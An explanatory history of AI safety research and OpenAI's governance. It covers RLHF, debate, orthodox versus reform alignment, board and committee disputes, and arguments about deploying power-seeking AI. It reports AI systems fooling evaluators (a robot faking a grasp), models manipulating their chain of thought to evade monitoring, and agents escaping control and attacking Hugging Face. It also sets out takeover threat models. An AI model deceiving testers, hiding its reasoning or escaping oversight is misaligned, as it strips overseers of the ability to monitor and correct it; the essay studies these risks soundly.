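"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested approaching scalable oversight by training a model to predict a person's judgement, so that the person would need to give it only occasionally. A year later, Christiano and Amodei did this with others at OpenAI and its rival DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who had criticised Yudkowsky in 2008.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the reward, and the rationalists feared that it would be the wrong one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one source of this concern. Their solution was to let the machine learn the rule from people's choices. The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human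 feedback (RLHF), has four steps, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in a simulation, at first more or less at random.
2. The software picks pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, or answers that they are equally good or that it is impossible to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour the person prefers.
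4. The agent trains to get high scores from the predictor, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

If the predictor gives the two clips total scores of *a* and *b*, the estimated probability that the person will prefer the first is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Chess ratings convert point differences into chances of winning in a similar way. Training adjusts the predictor to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The researchers trained several predictors at once and mostly asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

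The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated robot called Hopper. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. When the team instead spent two hours writing a reward rule by hand, the backflip was less elegant. DeepMind (2017) gave backflips as an example of what a non-expert could teach the system, but according to the paper, the researchers provided the feedback for this one themselves. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of standard robot tasks. It did less well on Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons, and with human feedback it never got past the first level of Q*bert.

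When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. In another failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Nobody had programmed the robot to deceive anyone. It learned to do this because people rewarded what looked right to them, and fooling them was the easiest way to look right. The team fixed the problem by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth.

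The method weakens one premise of the rationalists' argument, because designers don't have to write down everything they value if people can recognise good behaviour when they see it. But designers then face the problem of behaviour that people can't judge, which Christiano later discussed in an essay on how AI might fail. OpenAI admitted at the time that the algorithm was only as good as the evaluator's intuition, and Amodei told The Register that the results were limited to very simple environments (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017).

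RLHF was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the minimum wage. RLHF later became central to training AI assistants, so a technique meant to make AI safer also helped to make it a product, which MIRI's theory was never likely to do.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

A person can recognise a backflip, but can't check a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AIs argue about questions too hard for people to judge directly, in front of a human judge. Each AI gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The AIs train by playing against each other, and each tries only to win.

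Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, but it can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments because strong debaters go straight to the point that decides the question. This depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

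They supported the claim with an analogy to interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover to test its statements. In the analogy, the judge is a computer program limited to calculations whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The problems it can solve alone make up the class P. If an AI offers a solution and the program only has to check it, the program can deal with the larger class NP. If a second AI can object, the program can settle questions of the form "is there a claim *x* that survives every reply *y*?" More rounds let it settle harder questions, and if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, it can solve any problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in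 Go with a limit on the number of moves.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob says which half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. For a number with *n* binary digits, this takes about *n* rounds instead of the 2^*n* tests needed to check every candidate. Because Bob can expose a false total this way, Alice's best strategy is to give the true one at the start.

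Debate is the most theoretical of OpenAI's three early proposals, and in that respect the closest to MIRI's style. But its theorem is about a way of training ordinary neural networks, and it assumes perfect debaters and a judge that never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues called the argument only an analogy and said experiments would be needed to find out whether debate works.

Their own experiment used small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, another neural network, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. One debater had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit that it named in advance. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels picked at random, and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the lying debater could change its answer during the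 game, the judge was right in only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The results were encouraging, but this was an easy case, partly because the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel as they could about a fact.

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) lists as its first concern that people might believe what they want to hear. If one debater starts with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the other may have no argument that works. The title of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) suggests that this is still a concern. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) pointed out a gap in the theory as well, which is that the honest debater might need an impossibly long computation to defend the truth. The paper gives rules under which a computation of manageable length is enough, even against a liar with far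 more computing power.

Researchers are still working on debate. Irving co-wrote *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

### Orthodox and reform

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas, took a year's leave in 2022 to work at OpenAI on what theoretical computer science could do for AI safety. OpenAI's staff recruited him by arguing that theorems about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks the claims of a powerful prover, were an excellent model for what AI safety needed. He had known the rationalists since about 2006, when many people read both his blog and Yudkowsky's, but had kept his distance.

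In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson said that a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to make progress, and that AI alignment had seemed to him to have neither. Without either, researchers can't tell when they are wrong and may end up working on whatever their leaders call important. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, he described MIRI's work as a lot of philosophical thinking from first principles, "almost a form of theology". He said he didn't mean this as an insult, since people who try to imagine a vastly superior mind have always been doing something like theology. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E changed his view of the field, because researchers could now test safety measures on real systems.

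Aaronson's criticism is a little hard on MIRI, which was trying to develop the missing theory when nobody had a GPT-3 to experiment on. He allowed that the lack of both theory and experiments might be nobody's fault. But he was right that MIRI didn't have the theory it wanted.

In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson borrowed labels from Judaism for two camps. The orthodox are Yudkowsky, MIRI and those who agree with them. The reformers, as far as he could tell, included a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies. He wrote that the orthodox worry almost entirely about an AI that deceives people while it prepares to destroy them, and expect it to go from seeming harmless to murderous in hours or days. Reformers worry at least as much about bad people using AI, and expect a "slow-moving trainwreck" that well-informed people can see coming. They also think safety research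 on existing systems is one of the only ways to learn which ideas are any good, while the orthodox have little interest in it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress and holds mostly orthodox views, replied in the comments that four of Aaronson's eight contrasts were unfair. He wrote that even Yudkowsky had often spoken of a takeoff lasting as long as six months. The labels are useful, but Aaronson, who described both sides, is a reformer himself.

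Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked questions that MIRI could have asked, so the two organizations were not neatly divided. In weekly calls, Aaronson told him about his projects. Sutskever would encourage him to continue, then say that he really wanted to know "the mathematical definition of goodness". He also wanted a formal account, in the language of complexity theory, of an AI that loves humanity. Aaronson promised to keep thinking about these questions and continued working on smaller problems.

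His main project was a watermark for text written by GPT. It would use a secret key to choose among likely next words, and anyone with the key could later detect the pattern. Detection usually needed only a few hundred words or parts of words, and he could prove a limit on how many it would need. Asking another AI to paraphrase the text would defeat the watermark. He also suggested a cryptographic off-switch. The watermark is a good example of reform research because it deals with a real but modest problem and its designer can tell whether it works.

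### Machines that deceive their testers

The orthodox reply is that success with weak systems may not carry over to more capable ones. A watermark or a round of human feedback works on a system that isn't trying to defeat it. A more capable AI might understand that it is being tested, behave well during the test, and pursue its own aims afterwards. Its test results would look the same as a safe system's. Kokotajlo asked Aaronson how anyone could learn from DALL-E's failures to align an agent that might be deceiving them. He agreed that it was hard to get feedback from reality about such agents, and said this was a main reason for orthodox pessimism, because people have a terrible record of solving problems without such feedback.

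Filan put a similar objection to Aaronson, who accepted part of it. Aaronson said that if AI went in one step from today's systems to ones that secretly plotted against us, the problem sounded impossible and we might as well give up. But he thought it more plausible that the ability to deceive would develop gradually, like every other ability. Someone had asked GPT to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, and it produced a condition named "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson compared this to the deception of a preschooler. He expected an AI with the guile of a schoolchild to come next, and said "we will be able to watch that happen".

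Gradual development would help, but people also have to notice the clumsy attempts and correct them in a way that makes the AI more honest rather than better at hiding. With the robot that misplaced its gripper, for example, extra lines in the picture stopped the trick, but the robot was still rewarded for satisfying the people watching. A trick they failed to notice would have earned the same reward as a real grasp.

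### OpenAI's position in 2026

*An Alien Mind*, an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published on 6 September 2026, supports both sides. He calls the study of deep learning "largely an experimental science" and describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. He says RLHF was key to training early AI assistants. He also reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though this is the company's judgement of its own product.

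In line with the orthodox view, he writes that the fundamental challenge is generalization, whether an AI will apply the values it learned in training to situations unlike those in training. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of this and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He wants future systems to keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them, but the orthodox say tests can't establish that a system will do this.

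As a recent example of partial generalization, he cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were clearly outside their task and against the spirit of their training. He adds that a model that starts with good values can learn, under enough pressure to achieve hard goals, to rationalize its actions as consistent with those values.

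Because it lacks a theory, OpenAI depends on being able to check its models, mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI has tried to reward only the results and leave the reasoning alone, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing out their reasoning.

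This is a problem for Aaronson's answer to Filan. As he expected, AI systems have misbehaved visibly, well before any of them could take over the world, and researchers have learned from it. But he was also counting on being able to watch deception develop, and OpenAI says its best means of watching is getting weaker as the models improve. The experimental approach has produced far more usable techniques than MIRI's did. Researchers haven't shown that those techniques will work on a system that can deceive its testers, and Pachocki doesn't claim they have. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

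OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment. MIRI wanted a theory of alignment before anyone built powerful AI, but under OpenAI's plan, powerful AI may have to develop that theory. People still do much of the work. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that over half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers delegated very little high-level planning. As researchers delegate more, OpenAI will rely more on advice from models it can't fully check about whether the next models are safe.

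## Influence on OpenAI's rules and board, and its critics

A researcher who finds that a model is unsafe can do little unless someone has the authority to stop the company from using it. OpenAI's founders meant to give that authority to the board, and over the next decade the company made several rules and promises with the same purpose. People with rationalist or effective altruist ties tried to hold OpenAI to them, with mixed results.

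### The board's consent

On 20 November 2015, three weeks before OpenAI launched, Altman sent Musk his plan for the organisation, which he still called YC AI, after Y Combinator. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board of a Delaware nonprofit and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Musk's reply, which OpenAI has published, came 41 minutes later and discussed ownership and pay but didn't mention the consent rule. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, and thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably work better.

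Altman evidently took seriously the possibility that OpenAI would make something too dangerous to release. But the email is evidence only of a plan, which covered only release. According to the rationalists' argument, a misaligned AI is dangerous as soon as it is running, whether or not customers can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when a rule about release would not have applied.

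### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. Its most unusual clause, which the policy archive ETO AGORA reproduces, commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI was worried that competition in the last stage before AGI would leave no time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but would typically act once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

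The clause answers part of Scott Alexander's objection to OpenAI, which concerned a race between the careful Dr. Good and the reckless Dr. Amoral. Under the Charter, two careful developers would not rush each other, but neither would be safer from a reckless one. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether its rival was careful, how close the rival was to building AGI, and who was ahead, so it could dispute any of these if it wanted to keep competing.

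OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles contains no such promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that the company would no longer step aside. But omitting a promise is weaker than withdrawing it, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain appears to count the clause, with the rest of the Charter, among the commitments that survived the October 2025 restructuring. The promise probably still stands on paper. OpenAI says in the new principles that it expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is closer to an agreed pause than to one company giving way to another.

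The principles are mainly about keeping AI out of the hands of a few companies. Desmarais reports that Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody had the ring. Musk had the same worry in 2015, and Alexander's objection about control also applies to the 2026 version.

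### The people who left for Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. The next year he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several former colleagues, including Chris Olah, his co-author on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Journalists usually describe this as a split over safety. Amodei has denied that he left because of Microsoft's investment, and has said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you can take people you trust and pursue your own. He seems to be saying politely that he didn't trust OpenAI's leaders enough, so his account may be close to the journalists'.

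These departures weakened effective altruism inside OpenAI and gave the company a serious competitor. That competitor was also the most obvious candidate for help under the Charter. To honour the clause, OpenAI's leaders might have to concede that their former colleagues should be the ones to finish building AGI.

### Who dismissed Altman in 2023, and why

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Many commentators blamed effective altruism. Four of the six board members voted to remove him: Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The other two members were Altman himself and Brockman. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects. Sutskever and D'Angelo had no comparable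 ties. With two votes out of six, neither pair could have removed Altman without the other.

The directors said they dismissed Altman over concerns about his honesty. Sutskever had written the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. People on a call after the dismissal told journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception, and that he replied, "I can't change my personality." Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger, notes in *OpenAI #16* that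 Altman doesn't recall saying this but doesn't deny it.

Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days after Altman's dismissal, said that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI commissioned the investigation and published only a summary, so its findings aren't conclusive, but they are consistent with what the directors who dismissed Altman said.

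Safety was still part of the quarrel. Toner also said that Altman had more than once given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures. A director who sees the board as humanity's last check on AGI will find that harder to forgive than one who sees it as the board of a software company. Effective altruism helps to explain why Toner and McCauley were directors, and perhaps why they were prepared to risk the company, but not the accusation against Altman, which came largely from Sutskever and Murati. It is therefore misleading to say that effective altruists removed Altman, though he might well have kept his job if the board had never included any.

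The board had the formal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley gave up their board seats.

### The Safety and Security Committee

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team that would look for a way to control superintelligence. Sutskever and Jan Leike, one of the inventors of RLHF, led the team. People familiar with it later told Fortune that it never received that much computing power. Both men resigned in May 2024, Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI broke up the team. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly when AGI arrived.

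"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors. Four of them (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and John Schulman) had worked at OpenAI and left by the end of 2024.

About two weeks after Leike resigned, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee led by four directors and gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the four, so he was helping to lead the body that would check his own decisions. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the committee that August. In September the company made Kolter chair, took Altman off the committee, and said its members could delay a release until they were satisfied about safety. This power is closer than any of OpenAI's other later rules to the one Altman proposed in 2015.

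The committee belongs to the nonprofit Foundation but also oversees the for-profit company. In *OpenAI*, a November 2025 interview from 80,000 Hours, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer discussed whether the committee would use its considerable powers. At the time, it had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff, and the company had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, appealed to the committee. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had worked with outside safety organisations within the norms of the time, and that their abrupt dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside evaluators, avoid developments that make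 models harder to monitor, and tell employees clearly what contact with outsiders it allows. This is their side of a dispute about their own conduct, but their complaint about unclear rules doesn't depend on whether the dismissals were justified.

Outsiders can see little of what the committee does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the committee may oversee the company's decisions about whether a model's protections are good enough. The company presents the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as its own, which leaves open whether the committee insisted on the delay, approved it or only heard about it.

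### Paul Christiano joins the board

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee. He also became a nonvoting observer on the board of the for-profit company. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

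In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he thought the danger had become acute because AI systems might soon be able to do all the work of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that this might happen within 18 months, while he thought it could take from several months to several years. If AI systems then improved themselves fast enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade, and the result would be superintelligence.

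He also argued that because developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, the agents could come to seek power, undermine human control and hide the evidence. He thought recent incidents had shown that this was more than theoretical. He expected that if anyone built superintelligence without better alignment, people would permanently lose control of it and most could die.

This is recognisably the rationalists' old argument, with a hard takeoff and instrumental convergence. The main change is the source of the bad aims. Omohundro reasoned about an ideal agent with a fixed goal, while Christiano described a training method that companies use every day. Christiano was also much less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky, putting the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 6% in each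 of the second and third years, if nothing has gone wrong before then, so he expected the danger to grow.

Christiano said that the numbers are his subjective beliefs, meant to give a rough idea of how big he thinks the problem is. He did not claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates. His joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He thought the whole industry, including OpenAI, was failing to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wanted outsiders to judge companies by verifiable behaviour and results.

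Two months later he gave several more estimates, in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the lectures, and *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the podcast. The figures are easy to confuse because they are estimates of different things.

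| Occasion (2026) | Event | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, September | Irreversible loss of control within one year | All things considered | 4% |
| Statement, September | Irreversible loss of control within three years | All things considered | 15% |
| Lectures, November | AI takeover | Developers go as fast as they can | About a coin flip |
| Lectures, November | Misalignment stops people living normally within a year | Overall | Maybe 20% |
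| Podcast, November | AI takeover within a year | Overall | More like 10% than 1% |
| Podcast, November | AI takeover within a year | Developers race without precautions | Significantly more than 10% |
| Podcast, November | Superintelligence within a year | The industry doesn't slow down | Maybe one in three |

Christiano had evidently become more worried, and he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. It is hard to say how much more worried he was, because his earlier 4% was already closer, as a ratio, to 10% than to 1%.

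On the podcast, he also proposed that developers immediately stop improving their training algorithms, because thieves could steal the improvements. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got far enough into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of their work on algorithms. Better security might take six to twelve months. He admitted that few people shared his view, and he was speaking as a private citizen, so the proposal is not evidence of the committee's views. By then he had spent two months on the committee, whose job is to notice when things start to go wrong. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi quotes him as saying that the laboratories' risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to notice this.

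Wilkins objects that a man with these beliefs should not sit on OpenAI's board. Christiano answers that OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and that developers can do a great deal on their own, including slowing down. Open Philanthropy gave much the same reason for its 2017 grant. Working from the inside is a reasonable bet only if the person there can change decisions, and so far there is no public evidence on whether they can.

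### Attention and present harms

Some critics think the movement has made people worry about the wrong things. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres made the broadest attack in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including Extropianism, rationalism and effective altruism, which Gebru and Torres trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both make AGI seem worth almost any sacrifice, while companies take artists' work without paying and exploit the workers who label their data. They also object that engineers test a product against its intended use, which nobody can do for a machine that is supposed to do everything. They would rather people built systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose.

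*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how the field produces its beliefs, looking at its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. In their account, a close community recruits people who share its moral convictions, and those people then produce the knowledge claims that support them. Members have since spread into companies, universities and government.

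The argument from eugenics is the weakest of these. The movement partly grew out of the Extropians' mailing list, but who first took an interest in an argument about reward-seeking agents doesn't affect whether it is sound. The charge of insularity is stronger, given the personal ties behind Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, because people that close can easily mistake their agreement for evidence. The best reply is that others have since come to similar worries by watching what AI agents do.

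In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether long-term fears about AI crowd out present ones. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it provides little evidence about money or researchers' time, since a grant to one project leaves less for another.

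Governments have pursued both harm to users and loss of control over AI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, many of them children, when California sued over OpenAI's escaped agents on 16 November 2026. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawyers dismiss "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blame the company's decisions, as Gebru and Torres might do. A few pages later, they show how urgent the problem is by quoting Christiano's sentence about irreversible loss of control, without naming him. He sits on the board of the Foundation, which is one of the two defendants.

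### Starting the race

Many rationalists make the second criticism themselves. People who feared a race to AGI helped create three of the main competitors. They helped DeepMind find investors, helped fund OpenAI, and founded Anthropic.

The usual reply is that the race would have happened anyway. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, a Google research group, had about 100,000 graphics processors, while OpenAI had 600. If he was right that hardware was the main thing still needed to build advanced AI, a company with Google's resources would have built it without help from LessWrong.

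But everyone who joins can give the same reply. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google, Anthropic's founders didn't fully trust OpenAI, and each new laboratory gave the others a reason to hurry. The pressure also changed OpenAI. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. He called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed the same day, and proposed turning the nonprofit into a for-profit research and hardware business from 2018, followed by a government project at an unknown date.

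Christiano's worry about theft is a new version of Alexander's worry about openness. Dr. Amoral can use Dr. Good's unpublished results if he can steal them, so any improvement a careful laboratory makes may also help a careless one.

A better defence is that the movement's members made the leading laboratories more careful. There is some evidence for this. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to pace the development of frontier AI, and Constantin reports Christiano's view that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. The criticism therefore depends on whether the influence the movement gained was worth the years of preparation the world lost because of it, which nobody can measure well. The movement plainly helped to create the competitors, but it is much less clear that powerful AI would have arrived many years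 later without it.

### Safety as advertising

The third criticism is that OpenAI adopted the language of safety because it attracted staff and goodwill. The founders did treat their mission partly as a recruiting tool. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement across nine annual tax returns. The software developer Simon Willison found that OpenAI added the word "safely" in 2022, then cut the statement in the 2024 version to a single sentence that doesn't mention safety. OpenAI replied that the changes served the same goal of benefiting humanity. It still uses the language of safety on its website (Fortune, 2026), as one would expect if the words were mainly for the public.

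The California Attorney General makes this criticism in a lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

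OpenAI's best defence is that it has made sacrifices to back up some of what it says about safety. It has paused training, held back a finished model and given a board seat to a man who says publicly that the industry is not on track. A company that wanted only a reputation for safety would have found easier ways to get it. But most of these steps came after the July attack, when OpenAI had strong reasons to look careful. Even insincere promises can have effects. OpenAI hired people who believed what it said about safety, and some of them have resigned, signed petitions or written to the board when they thought it was breaking its word.

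In September 2026 Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of the pledge. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet.

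Apollo's terms show how much independence the evaluators have. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

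## The argument that people will deploy a misaligned AI and give it power

OpenAI's safety committee and outside evaluators exist to stop the company from deploying a misaligned AI. A sceptic may wonder why the company would ever want to deploy one, since an AI with the wrong aims sounds like a bad product, and the company's own staff would be among the victims if it did serious harm.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a good version of the sceptic's case before answering it. If nobody could build aeroplanes that reliably stayed in the air, people wouldn't fly, so we wouldn't see them dying in crashes all the time. Similarly, if developers can't give cleaning robots the right objectives, they will probably have trouble selling them, and few will be in homes where they could kill a cat. Failures are also expensive. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated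 $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Anyone who thinks people will give power to a misaligned AI has to explain why they would do so despite these incentives.

### Access, authority and dependence

People give an AI power when they grant it access to tools and accounts, authority to act unless somebody stops it, or a role they depend on. An AI can have one of these without the others.

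A chatbot that only answers questions has very little access and no authority, since its users decide what to do with the answers. But people can come to depend on it, and if millions of them ask it which medicine to take or how to vote, it affects what happens. Carlsmith counts this as deployment, which he defines as the point where an AI moves from testing into a position of real influence, even if the influence works only through people who follow its instructions.

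A coding agent, which writes and runs software, needs access to files, a command line and often passwords to be useful. Its user can approve every command, but after approving dozens of harmless ones, many people would rather let the agent run commands without asking, which gives it authority as well as access. The company may later become dependent on the agent if it writes so much of the company's software that none of the staff understand it.

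A firm may need to let a trading system trade without approval from the start, because prices can change faster than a person can approve each trade. The firm may restrict the system's access, perhaps to a single account with a limit on losses. The firm begins to depend on the system when the human traders leave and nobody replaces them.

An administrator can cancel a password in a minute. The coding agent's user can go back to approving commands, although the work will take longer. To end its dependence, the trading firm would have to hire new traders and might lose money while they learned the job.

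Sceptics ask why people would give power to a misaligned AI. This is hard to explain if "power" means command of an army, but much easier if it means a password or a day of unsupervised work, because people already give these to software they don't fully understand.

### Five premises

The argument that people will give power to a misaligned AI, and regret it, has five premises:

1. A capable AI is worth most when it can act, so its owners have a reason to give it access and authority.
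2. Rivals press each developer to allow this, including developers who would rather wait.
3. A misaligned system can look good enough to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems that people deploy will then seek more power than people gave them.
5. People will find it hard to take back what they gave.

The first three premises are enough to answer the sceptic. If they are true, someone will give power to a misaligned AI because it is useful and appears to be safe, and nobody involved has to be stupid or wicked. They don't show that anything terrible will follow. A misaligned trading system might lose its owner a lot of money and do no other harm. The fourth and fifth premises are needed to show that one firm's mistake could endanger everyone else. (Power might also pass to AI through many small replacements of people, without anyone deciding to hand it over, but that is a separate argument.)

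### From 65% to 5%

Carlsmith wrote his version at Open Philanthropy, with comments from Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and Karnofsky, among others. It doesn't require a hard takeoff, a single AI that dominates the world, or an agent that maximises a utility function, all assumptions that critics of the rationalists had disputed.

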